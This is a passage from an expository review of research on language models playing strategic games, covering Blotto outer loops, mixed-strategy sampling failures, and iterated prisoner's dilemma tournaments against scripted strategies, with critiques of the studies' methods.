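Kempinski and colleagues then placed the model inside an outer loop, a program that calls the model repeatedly, tests or combines its answers, and uses the results in the next prompts. They built three versions, which differ in the opponents the model must respond to.

The first version responds only to the previous level. (The paper calls it BRIRLM, for Best Response Iterative Reasoning Language Model.) Each round has three steps:

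1. The program draws allocations from the previous level's mixture. For each one, it tells the model that the opponent will probably play it and asks for a response. The responses become the candidates.
2. The program draws a new sample from the previous level, calculates each candidate's average payoff against it, and records the winner.
3. The program repeats the second step many times. A candidate's share of the wins becomes its probability in the next level's mixture.

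The second version, FPIRLM, follows the same steps but draws opponents from all earlier levels. It is based on fictitious play, a procedure from around 1950 in which each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far.

The third version, PSROLM, keeps a growing list of allocations that starts with two random ones. In each round, the program computes a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to that list and prompts the model to respond to allocations drawn from that equilibrium. The program then adds the model's most frequent response to the list and recomputes the equilibrium. A bad suggestion does little harm, because the new equilibrium can give it a probability of zero.

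| Loop | The model responds to | Rounds run | Exploitability | Rounds until stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIRLM | The last level | 10 | 1 | Never stable |
| FPIRLM | All earlier levels | 10 | 0.22 | 5 |
| PSROLM | The equilibrium of the strategies found so far | 25 | 0.27 | 22 |

BRIRLM cycled every three rounds. As with the three allocations compared in the first section, each level beats the one before it but may lose to the one two levels below. At its peaks, BRIRLM reached the highest payoffs of the three methods, but its results depended heavily on the round in which the researchers stopped it.

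FPIRLM avoids this problem because a response has to do well against a mixture of all earlier levels. PSROLM was slower. Its exploitability stayed high for about seven rounds before falling, then rose again from round 17, when the program began replacing strategies on the list to save computation.

All three loops earned at least as much as direct prompting and chain-of-thought prompting in every round. The improvement looks smaller when the scripted baselines are included, since scores of 0.22 and 0.27 are much closer to the 0.31 of uniform random play than to the 0 of equilibrium sampling.

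The ranking of the loops also changed from game to game. In an auction where every bidder pays, PSROLM had an exploitability of 0.059, while the other two scored about 0.64. In a game where two coaches each choose the order of four tennis players, FPIRLM had the lowest exploitability, 0.09, and PSROLM scored 0.6. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, all three loops reached zero within two rounds, as expected, since defection is always the best response.

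### What the simulator contributes

The loops left Llama-2-70B unchanged but added a program that contained the exact payoff rule. This program could either discard bad candidates or compute an equilibrium, neither of which the model had to do. Kempinski and colleagues describe the loops as a "safety net" against the model's mistakes. Their results show that a model and a simulator together can play better than the model alone, but not that the model became better at reasoning about opponents.

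Similar loops can run without a language model. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) compared several on a Blotto game with three areas and ten coins. Self-play, which produces a single agent, did worst, and methods that respond to a whole population of strategies did better. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) offers a likely reason: Blotto players have to use mixed strategies, which are difficult for standard best-response algorithms. BRIRLM's cycling therefore probably comes from the design of the loop rather than from anything specific to language models.

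Simulated play can also find strategies that have won tournaments. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) applied fictitious play to Arad and Rubinstein's six-field game. The resulting mixture contained 11,008 allocations, counting reorderings of the same numbers as one. The allocation that had won both of Arad and Rubinstein's tournaments was the 47th new best response found.

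Kempinski and colleagues compared their loops with the two prompting methods and with uniform random play, but these comparisons don't separate the model's contribution from the simulator's. A useful control would run the same loops with random allocations in place of the model's suggestions. If the scores stayed the same, the model would have contributed nothing. Because there are only 45 allocations, a program could also test every one in each round without any suggestions. Fictitious play with exact best responses approaches equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, so such a program would eventually get below 0.22.

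The paper also proves that a simplified PSROLM eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium if the model has some chance of suggesting every possible strategy, because the list then grows until it contains all of them. A random generator meets the same condition, so the theorem does not depend on good suggestions. It is also of little help in a game like the human tournament, where the list could grow to about 352 billion allocations. Good suggestions from a model could be valuable in a game of that size, but the 45-allocation experiment cannot show whether Llama-2-70B would have supplied them.

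### How far the scores are out of date

Llama-2-70B, released in 2023, was not a strong player even among models of its time. In *GTBench* (2024), a set of strategic games for language models, its chat version did significantly worse than GPT-3.5 and a smaller model trained on code. The exploitability scores are best read as a record of how an older model played.

Prompting could also achieve more in 2023 than the Blotto results suggest. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) tested an OpenAI code model on 35 games in which two players simultaneously choose between two actions. The model found the best response in 10 games when asked directly and in 17 when told to think step by step. When the prompt included two worked examples that went through the possible actions and compared their values, it found all 35. However, the prompts told the model to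 assume that its opponent chose at random, so it never needed to randomize its own choice. Each game also had only four outcomes, which are far easier to check than Blotto's 45 × 45.

Other researchers left less of the reasoning to the model. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) reports that models strayed further from rational play as payoff tables grew and proposes step-by-step workflows to help them compute equilibria. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) is about translating a game's written description into the kind of formal description that equilibrium-finding software needs.

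Current models are much better than Llama-2-70B at responding to a known strategy, which is the task the loops gave it. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated new card games with betting and gave five models the rules and their opponent's complete strategy, written as a program by another model. On five games that could be solved exactly, the worst possible response scored 0 and the best scored 1. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B scored between 0.97 and 1.02 (scores above 1 reflect luck), while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53. A current model would probably give the loops much better candidates, although these games were not Blotto.

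### Computing a mixture and playing it

Newer models have a different weakness in that they can often work out a mixed strategy but do not play it. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Foster raised the first player's prize for matching on one option, called Top, to as much as eight times the base amount. In equilibrium, the first player should still choose Top half of the time, so that the second player cannot gain by favouring either option. The second player should favour the option without the large prize.

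With reasoning switched on, all six models pursued the prize, choosing Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies when it was largest. In an earlier experiment, 96% of human subjects did the same. Foster read a sample of replies to see why. In all 48 sampled replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and (as second player) Claude Haiku 5.5, the model computed the equilibrium mixture correctly, then argued for one action.

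A second task required no strategy. Foster told each model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/4, and the other letter otherwise. Without a source of random numbers, the models nearly always chose the more likely letter. Foster then offered them a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The error columns show the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and the actual frequency.

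| Model | Error without tool | Error with tool | Share of decisions in the game that used the tool, at larger prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | Nearly all |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (largest prize only) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% |

The tool almost solved the problem when Foster supplied the probabilities, but not when the models had to choose them. Gemma 4 rarely used it in the game. Nemotron used it often but still played the wrong mixture as the second player. An opponent who had studied past choices could earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models. Foster found no significant gain against Haiku or Luna.

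Showing models their past choices did not make their later choices random either. When the stated probability was one half, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with about 50% expected from random choice. In repeated Blotto, an opponent could exploit the same habit by preparing for allocations other than the player's last one.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, link the problem to the training that makes models follow instructions. In every model family they could compare, the instruction-tuned model sampled worse than its base version, and the gap widened with each training stage. The same models could describe a distribution accurately in a single answer.

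This matters for the direct prompting method, which relied on Llama-2-70B giving different answers to the same prompt. A current model might return one sensible allocation nearly every time, and its exploitability would then be close to 1, worse than Llama-2-70B's near-random play. It would be fairer to ask the model for a list of allocations with probabilities and have a program sample from it. This would measure the model's choice of strategy separately from its ability to produce random numbers.

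Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, used a similar separation in a game that resembles Blotto. Each player has seven horses of different speeds and secretly picks one per race, using each horse once. Choosing uniformly among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before every race, the program offered each model an optional random pick. The weaker models ignored the random picks whatever the prompt, while the stronger ones took them more often when the prompt said that uniform play was the equilibrium. Against weaker opponents, the stronger models sensibly stopped randomising and exploited predictable play. The study had only five models and ten tournaments per pair, and its clearest result came from a prompt that stated the equilibrium strategy.

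### When failing to mix is costly

Predictable play does not always lead to large losses. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their card games and had ten models play against the equilibrium. The five strongest models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. They also gave each model the identical prompt ten times at decisions where the equilibrium randomises. None of the models randomised as the equilibrium does, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these decisions. An opponent who knew this habit would still have gained only about 0.02 chips per deal from it, assuming that Astra played the rest of the game at equilibrium.

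One likely reason is that the cards are random, so a player who always bets with a king and never with a queen is still hard to predict for an opponent who cannot see the card. Blotto has no hidden cards, and both players start with the same known budget, so a player can be unpredictable only by varying the allocation.

Equilibrium play can also be the wrong choice against a weak opponent. In one three-card game, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra correctly derived in their written reasoning an equilibrium that includes bluffing with the lowest card 9 times out of 13. Astra lost six chips per bluff against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time it held the middle card.

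No published Blotto experiment appears to give a current reasoning model both a random number generator and the ability to run code. In the 45-allocation game, such a model could list every match-up, solve for an equilibrium and draw an allocation from it, so success would mainly show programming skill. A game with nine fields and a majority rule would be a harder test, because the model could not list every allocation and would have to choose which ones to simulate.

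## Prompted models against scripted strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Researchers have matched prompted models against scripted strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma to see how the models use the evidence each round adds about the opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models mostly finished in the middle of the rankings. They differed sharply only when the game was so likely to end after each round that cooperation was no longer worthwhile. Gemini 2.5 Flash then defected almost always, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated almost always. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, found a similar split among larger models, though those models did not divide by company.

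### The scripted opponents

A scripted opponent follows the same rule whichever model it meets, so differences in play must come from the models or from chance. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives this as one reason for using 13 of them. The other is that well-known scripts serve as reference points for describing a model's behaviour. Six scripts cover most of what researchers want to test:

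| Script | Rule | What a game against it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move | Whether a player keeps up cooperation that pays |
| Grim Trigger | Cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for good | Whether a player can resist even one trial defection |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Cooperates first, then repeats its move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0 | Whether a player discovers that repeated defection pays |
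| Random | Tosses a coin every round | Whether a player gives up on an opponent it cannot influence |
| Prober | Cooperates, defects, cooperates; then plays Tit for Tat if the other player kept cooperating, and otherwise defects for good | Whether a player lets one unprovoked defection pass |
| Bayesian | Estimates which of four simple strategies the opponent is using and plays the best response to the likeliest | How a player compares with explicit opponent modelling |

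When Prober defects in round 2, Tit for Tat defects in round 3. Prober then classifies Tit for Tat as uncooperative, and the two soon defect in every round.

The Bayesian script considers whether its opponent is playing Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger, permanent cooperation or permanent defection, and updates the probability of each after every move with Bayes' theorem. If the opponent opens with cooperation, the script rules out permanent defection. The other three strategies look identical until the script defects, so it can tell them apart only by defecting, which risks ending the cooperation.

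Payne and Alloui-Cros used these six scripts and four more. Generous Tit for Tat cooperates after 10% of the opponent's defections. Suspicious Tit for Tat defects first, then copies the opponent's previous move. Gradual answers each defection with as many defections as the opponent has made so far, then cooperates twice. Alternator switches between cooperation and defection regardless of what the opponent does.

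### When cooperation pays

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always cooperating is a best response to Tit for Tat if the continuation probability w is at least 2/3, as the first section showed. The threshold for Grim Trigger is lower.

Grim Trigger never returns to cooperation, so a player who defects once does best to keep defecting. Permanent defection earns 5 + w/(1 − w) points, the same as against Tit for Tat. Steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − w), which is at least as much when w is at least 1/2.

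Grim Trigger's punishment is the harshest possible, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 point a round against any opponent. If w is below 1/2, steady mutual cooperation is therefore not a best response to any strategy.

A permanent defector can exploit Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. The defector gets 5 points in the first round, and the script then switches to defection, so both get 1. The script counts this as a loss and switches back to cooperation, and the defector gets 5 again. If w is the probability of another round, the defector's expected total is (5 + w)/(1 − w²), which exceeds the 3/(1 − w) from cooperation by 2/(1 + w). This gain is always between 1 and 2 points per game, so defection scores higher at any termination probability, but the gain is a very small share of the total in a long game.

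The next table gives expected points per game at the three termination probabilities Payne and Alloui-Cros used. The values don't account for their 30-round cap, which has little effect.

| Opponent | Player's plan | 10% termination | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat or Grim Trigger | Always cooperate | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Tit for Tat or Grim Trigger | Always defect | 14 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Tit for Tat | Alternate, defecting first | 26.3 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
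| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Always cooperate | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Always defect | 31.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Random | Always cooperate | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| Random | Always defect | 30 | 12 | 4 |

When the game has a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, the continuation probability w is 0.9 or 0.75, and cooperating with a reciprocating opponent is the best response. At 75%, w is 0.25, and cooperation does worse than defection against every script in the table. A player who understands the game should therefore play much the same way at 10% and 25% and switch to defection at 75%.

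### The cooperation profile

A cooperation profile gives the probability that a player cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round: both players cooperated (CC), the player cooperated and the opponent defected (CD), the player defected and the opponent cooperated (DC), or both defected (DD).

| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim Trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
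| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Forgiver punishes a defection once and otherwise cooperates. Like Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, it is weak against a permanent defector, which scores 5 and 1 points in alternating rounds.

A profile describes these scripts completely, apart from their first move. For a player who looks further back, it is only an average over different histories, so two players with the same profile could behave differently against the same opponent.

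### Seven tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros started each of their first six tournaments with 24 agents: two copies of each of the ten scripts and two copies of each of two language models. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every agent played every other, which made 276 matches when all 24 were present. Before each move, each model received a prompt with the payoffs, the termination probability, up to 20 rounds of history and the goal of maximising its total score. The model had to write a short reason before choosing its move.

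Two of the seven tournaments used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Four used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in one of these the researchers put a Random agent back into the population in each phase. The seventh added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and had fewer participants.

| Tournament | Cooperation rate, Gemini | Cooperation rate, GPT | Final copies, Gemini | Final copies, GPT | Most numerous at the end |
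|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | 2 | 2 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (6) |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 2 | 2 | Tit for Tat (3) |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 | 2 | No change from the start |
| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Newer models, 10%, Random returns | 84.4% | 87.3% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and Generous Tit for Tat (4 each) |
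| Three companies, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 6 | 3 | Bayesian and Gemini (6 each) |

The models ranked between 4th and 9th of 12 in score per move in the first six tournaments, though the abstract calls them "highly competitive". At 10% termination, the Bayesian script grew from two copies to seven, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two and GPT-4o-mini gained one.

The clearest result comes from the tournament in which matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, so about three quarters of them lasted only one round. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time, which is the best strategy in theory. GPT-4o-mini cooperated more than it had in the longer games and never defected first. At least seven of the ten scripts open with cooperation, so defecting in the first round earned Gemini 5 points against them, while cooperating earned GPT-4o-mini 3.

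Payne and Alloui-Cros also see strategic adjustment in Gemini's lower cooperation rate at 25% than at 10%. This is less convincing, because cooperating with Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger still scores higher than defecting at 25%. After mutual cooperation, Gemini cooperated again 98% of the time at 25%, compared with 99% at 10%. Games are also shorter at 25%, which leaves less time for long runs of mutual cooperation and could by itself lower the overall rate.

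### How scores became extinctions

After each phase, a program worked out how many copies of each strategy would enter the next one. Let N be a strategy's current number of copies, F its average score per move, and F̄ the average of all the strategies' scores, with each strategy counted once. The new number is

N′ = N × (F/F̄)²,

rounded to a whole number. If the total came to more than 24, the program removed agents one by one from the lowest-scoring strategy that still had any. If it came to less, the program added copies of the highest-scoring strategy.

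Squaring amplifies a lead, so a strategy that scores 20% above average multiplies its population by 1.44 and would grow more than fourfold if it kept that lead for all four updates. But rounding hides many differences in small populations. A strategy with two copies must score at least 12% above average to gain a third copy, or more than 13% below average to lose one. In the 25% tournament with the newer models, the population counts didn't change in five phases, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as a balance between cooperative and exploitative play. The counts imply only that all twelve strategies stayed between those two thresholds. Even Random survived, so survival in that tournament is weak evidence of skill.

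Removing the surplus is the harshest step. These are the published counts for the 75% tournament:

| Phase | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Suspicious Tit for Tat | GPT-4o-mini | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Under the formula alone, a strategy with two copies disappears only if it scores less than half the average. Gradual and Prober still disappeared after the first phase, probably because the formula produced too many agents. If Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat doubled to four copies each and the other ten strategies kept two, there were 28 agents, four too many, and the program had to remove the four lowest-ranked. GPT-4o-mini very likely disappeared the same way one phase later.

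Gemini averaged 2.207 points per move over the whole tournament and GPT-4o-mini averaged 2.171, but the small gap is misleading because the two averages cover different opponents. GPT-4o-mini played only in the first two phases, when cooperators were still common. Gemini also played in the last two, when almost everyone defected and nearly every move earned 1 point.

Gemini's average appears to give each phase equal weight, which would mean it earned roughly 3 points a move over the first three phases. If every move counted equally, it would have needed about 5 points a move in those phases, the maximum, because about 70% of its moves came in the last two. The gap was large while GPT-4o-mini was still in the game and shrank later, after Gemini had no opponents left to exploit. Gemini's success also left the population worse off, since mutual defection earns a third of what mutual cooperation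 does.

### The three-company final

The last tournament had a 10% termination probability and started with 20 agents, four each of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Bayesian and Random. Bayesian and Gemini finished with six copies each, Claude with five, GPT-4o-mini with three and Random with none.

Small differences in score probably had large effects here. GPT-4o-mini fell from five copies in phase 3 to three in phase 4, in the same update that eliminated the last Random agent. Suppose Random scored 1.5 points a move and the other four strategies all scored about 2.9. The average would then be 2.62, and the formula would give Bayesian, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini six copies each and Claude five. That makes 23 agents for 20 places, so the lowest scorer of the four would lose three copies even if it was only slightly behind. These scores are invented, but they reproduce the published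 counts exactly if GPT-4o-mini was last, so its fall to three copies does not show that it played much worse than Claude.

The profiles differ more than the final counts do:

| Player and tournament | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 10% | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini, final | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, final | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
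| Claude 3 Haiku, final | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Bayesian, final | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

All the models nearly always continued mutual cooperation, but they differed in what they did after it broke down. Claude cooperated again 63% of the time when an opponent had just exploited it, while Gemini did so 9% of the time.

GPT-4o-mini forgave three times as often in the final 10% tournament as in the earlier one. The model and the termination probability were the same, but the opponents had changed. A defection by a partner who usually cooperates is different from one in a long series of defections, yet a profile counts both as CD. Pal and colleagues make the related objection that the models saw up to 20 rounds of history, so these frequencies are "cumulative behavioral statistics" and not the rules the models followed.

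Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini cooperated more in the final because it realised that its opponents were not simple automatons. A simpler explanation is reciprocity, since any reciprocating player cooperates more when its opponents do. Tit for Tat, which has no model of its opponent, cooperates in about half of all rounds against Random and in every round against a cooperator.

### How much one run can show

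The researchers ran each tournament only once, and the winner of a single run can depend on chance. If Axelrod's second tournament had been repeated, another entry would have won almost a third of the time. The reversal at 75% is too large to be luck, since Gemini's 2.2% comes from more than a thousand moves, but the differences of one or two copies in the other tournaments could easily be due to chance.

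The two 10% tournaments without a returning Random agent had the same ten scripts and differed only in their four language-model agents. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift rose to six copies with the older models and stayed at two with the newer ones, while Bayesian ended with three copies with the older models and seven with the newer ones. The better language models may have shifted the balance between the scripts, but the difference could also be chance, and one run of each tournament is not enough to tell.

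Random match lengths also add noise. Longer matches account for much of the newer Gemini's gain in average score per match against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, from 29.34 to 37.65, which Payne and Alloui-Cros credit to its steadier cooperation. No player can average more than 3 points a round against that script, apart from 2 extra points for defecting in the last round, so the 20 matches behind the higher figure must have lasted about 12 rounds on average instead of the expected 10.

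Some of the paper's text is also inconsistent with its tables. The text describes the older GPT model as declining at 25% termination, but the table shows it with two copies throughout. The text reports four final copies of Gemini in the tournament with returning Random agents, but the table shows three.

The models were small and not well matched. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, more than a year before Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can also reason at length before it answers. Payne and Alloui-Cros call the differences in play "strategic fingerprints" and describe them company by company. But the tournaments included only one current model per company, so we cannot separate a company's style from the effects of its model's age or reasoning ability.

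### Asking for the strategy directly

Pal and colleagues avoided some of these problems by not playing matches in their main experiments. They described the game in neutral language, with options L and R in place of cooperation and defection. They told each model the outcome of the previous round and asked for its next move, 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes. They also asked for a first-round move 50 times. The answers give a cooperation profile that does not depend on an opponent pool.

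With the standard payoffs and a game lasting "several rounds", the frequencies of cooperation were as follows:

| Model | First round | CC | CD | DC | DD | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Grim Trigger |
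| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous Tit for Tat |

In a game that never ends, each of these strategies is in Nash equilibrium with a copy of itself. With a termination probability of 1%, only those of GPT-4o and Llama are, but a player would gain very little by deviating from the other three. Against Claude's Forgiver strategy, for example, a permanent defector can earn 2/(1 + w) points more than a cooperator, where w is the probability of another round. At w = 0.99, that is about 1 point in 300.

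The researchers then told the models that the game had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round. At 50%, cooperation is only just a best response to Grim Trigger and is no longer one to Tit for Tat. Claude answered exactly as before at every value. Llama played Grim Trigger at all four, or very nearly. GPT-4o and GPT-5 always opened with cooperation, but GPT-5 became less likely to restore cooperation after a breakdown as the chance of ending rose. After exploiting the other player, it cooperated 86% of the time at 1% and 18% of the time at 50%.

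Gemini's first-round cooperation rate fell from 98% when the termination probability was 1% to either 20% or 46% when it was 50%. Two tables in the supplement give different figures for the 50% condition.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 adjusted most sensibly. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning effort set to high, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, while there is no mention of reasoning in the settings for the other three models. This fits the earlier contrast between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, but it points to reasoning rather than company style, because only one of OpenAI's two models adjusted this well, though five models are too few to be sure.

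The models fell into different groups when the payoffs changed. Pal and colleagues set the payoffs at 10 points for mutual cooperation, x for mutual defection, 10 + x for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Under these payoffs, cooperation is a best response to both Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger if w is at least x/10, so it becomes harder to sustain as x rises. As x rose from 1 to 9, Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 92% to 10%, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o became less willing to cooperate after mutual defection. Llama's answers varied without a clear pattern, and Claude's did not change.

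Claude's choices depended at least partly on whether more rounds would follow. When the prompt described a single round with no further interaction, it defected 50 times out of 50, as did GPT-4o and GPT-5. Gemini cooperated 8 times. Llama cooperated all 50 times, although defection is the better move in a single round whatever the other player does.

The five models also played each other in games of ten rounds. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, all of them cooperated throughout. When told that it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. The other four could have gained 2 more points by defecting in that round, without risking retaliation. None of the five defected in every round, as backward induction prescribes, but people rarely do either.

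A one-round profile cannot show how a model's choice depends on earlier rounds, even when researchers ask for the profile directly. In another experiment, the prompts described the previous two rounds. Claude had always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but it now defected every time if the other player had exploited it in the round before that. GPT-5 had never cooperated right after being exploited, but it now cooperated 46 times out of 50 if it had exploited the other player first. It seems to have treated the other player's defection as fair retaliation.

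### A tournament of model strategies only

Pal and colleagues also calculated how the five models' profiles would score against one another in 15 versions of the experiment with no competitive or cooperative wording. Claude came first in 12 versions when each profile also played a copy of itself and in 11 when it did not.

Forgiver's success came in an unusually friendly pool. In the standard version, every model except Gemini always opened with cooperation, and all five always continued mutual cooperation. The other four therefore score exactly 3 points a round against each other, and only their games against Gemini can separate their scores. In the 18% of games that Gemini opens with a defection, Claude soon returns to mutual cooperation, while GPT-4o's Grim Trigger never does. No scripted strategy took part, so the result does not show how Forgiver would do against Random, Prober or a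 permanent defector.

### The tournament with 240 scripts

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) used the largest opponent pool in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*. They matched language models with 240 scripted strategies in games that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% termination probability, and repeated each pairing with 20 random seeds. They conclude that the models did at least as well as the best scripts.

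The paper lacks the evidence needed to check this. It does not name the models or rank them alongside the 240 scripts. Its main measure is how many wins a model accumulates, and it reports an average advantage of "12.6 wins per round" without explaining that figure.

Match wins are a poor measure of performance in this game. A player that always defects never scores less than its opponent, so it never loses a match, but it earns little against opponents that retaliate. Tit for Tat never outscores its opponent in a match, yet it won both of Axelrod's tournaments on total points.

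The reported payoffs are also doubtful. Against fixed strategies, the models cooperated in 81.4% of rounds and had an average payoff of 4.25. A cooperator earns at most 3 points in a round and a defector at most 5, so a player with that cooperation rate can average at most about 3.4. The figures could be correct if "payoff" means something other than points per round, but the paper does not define the term. An appendix also lists Suspicious Tit for Tat as forgiving every defection, although its rule is to answer each one with a defection. Without a published ranking, readers can learn little from the tournament about where language models stand among the scripts. Singh and colleagues separately tested how models respond when an opponent changes strategy mid-game.

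### Whether the opponent pool explains the disagreements

The studies' results differ most visibly on how well forgiveness works. Claude 3 Haiku finished behind Bayesian and Gemini in the three-company final, while Claude Sonnet 4's forgiving strategy won most of the calculated tournaments. The mix of opponents explains at least part of this difference, because forgiveness does little harm among players who hardly ever defect first but is a liability against Bayesian and Gemini, which rarely return to cooperation after a defection. The contrast is weak evidence, though, since Claude 3 Haiku ended only one copy behind the leaders.

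The pool cannot explain why the profiles themselves differ so much. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time after an opponent exploited it, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. GPT-4o-mini did so 47% of the time in the final, and GPT-4o never did. Pal and colleagues used different models, but they also showed only one round and required a one-letter answer with no explanation. Payne and Alloui-Cros showed the whole recent history and asked for a reason first. No published comparison changes the model, the history shown and the response format one at a time.

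Studies also conflict on how models respond to termination probabilities. According to Pal and colleagues, an earlier study by Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt mentioned even a very small termination probability. GPT-4o kept cooperating when the probability was 50%. The opponent pool can hardly explain the difference, because GPT-4o's answers involved no opponent. The cause must lie in the model or the prompt, and prompts can have large effects. Adding one sentence about maximising points made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost all the time.

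The two better-documented studies both found that most models begin by cooperating and nearly all continue after mutual cooperation, which is a sound way to play a long game against opponents who reciprocate. They also found that only some models play differently when the game is short.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the evolutionary tournaments with the models of 2026, but simpler designs have produced some results. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a repeated cooperation game in which Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 faced counterparts that played either a generous strategy or an extortionist one, which aims to take the larger share of any gains from cooperation. The models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous counterparts and 17.7% with extortionist ones. All three cooperated more with the generous counterparts,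 but the difference was smallest for GPT 5.2.

Their overall cooperation rates were similar: 56.7% for Claude, 54.4% for GPT and 52.3% for Gemini. The same paper found larger differences among models that do not reason before answering, which again suggests that some of the contrast between companies in 2025 came from comparing models with different reasoning abilities. But the study with 13 scripted opponents concluded that models from different companies and generations have converged in competitive games and still diverge on cooperation. The other paper used only two kinds of counterpart, which may be too few to reveal these differences.

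*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests four models (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) in separate ten-round games against Tit for Tat, Random, permanent cooperation and permanent defection, with 30 runs per condition. Four scripts are a narrow pool of opponents, but 30 runs can separate a model's habits from luck, which a single tournament cannot do.

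## Models that write a strategy in advance

Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies in advance instead of prompting them for each move, and a 2026 extension applied the design to four newer models. In both studies, programs written to be aggressive usually did worse than cooperative and neutral ones. This could be because the models are biased toward cooperation or because defection rarely helps in a long game, and neither experiment can distinguish the two explanations.

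### Choosing each move or writing a program

| | Prompted model | Model-written program |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | The rules and the match so far | The rules, and sometimes results of earlier matches |
| What it can revise | Its approach, after any round | Nothing during a match |
| Where chance enters | Every answer | The writing of the program, and any random choices in the code |
| Cost | One model call per move | A few calls per program |
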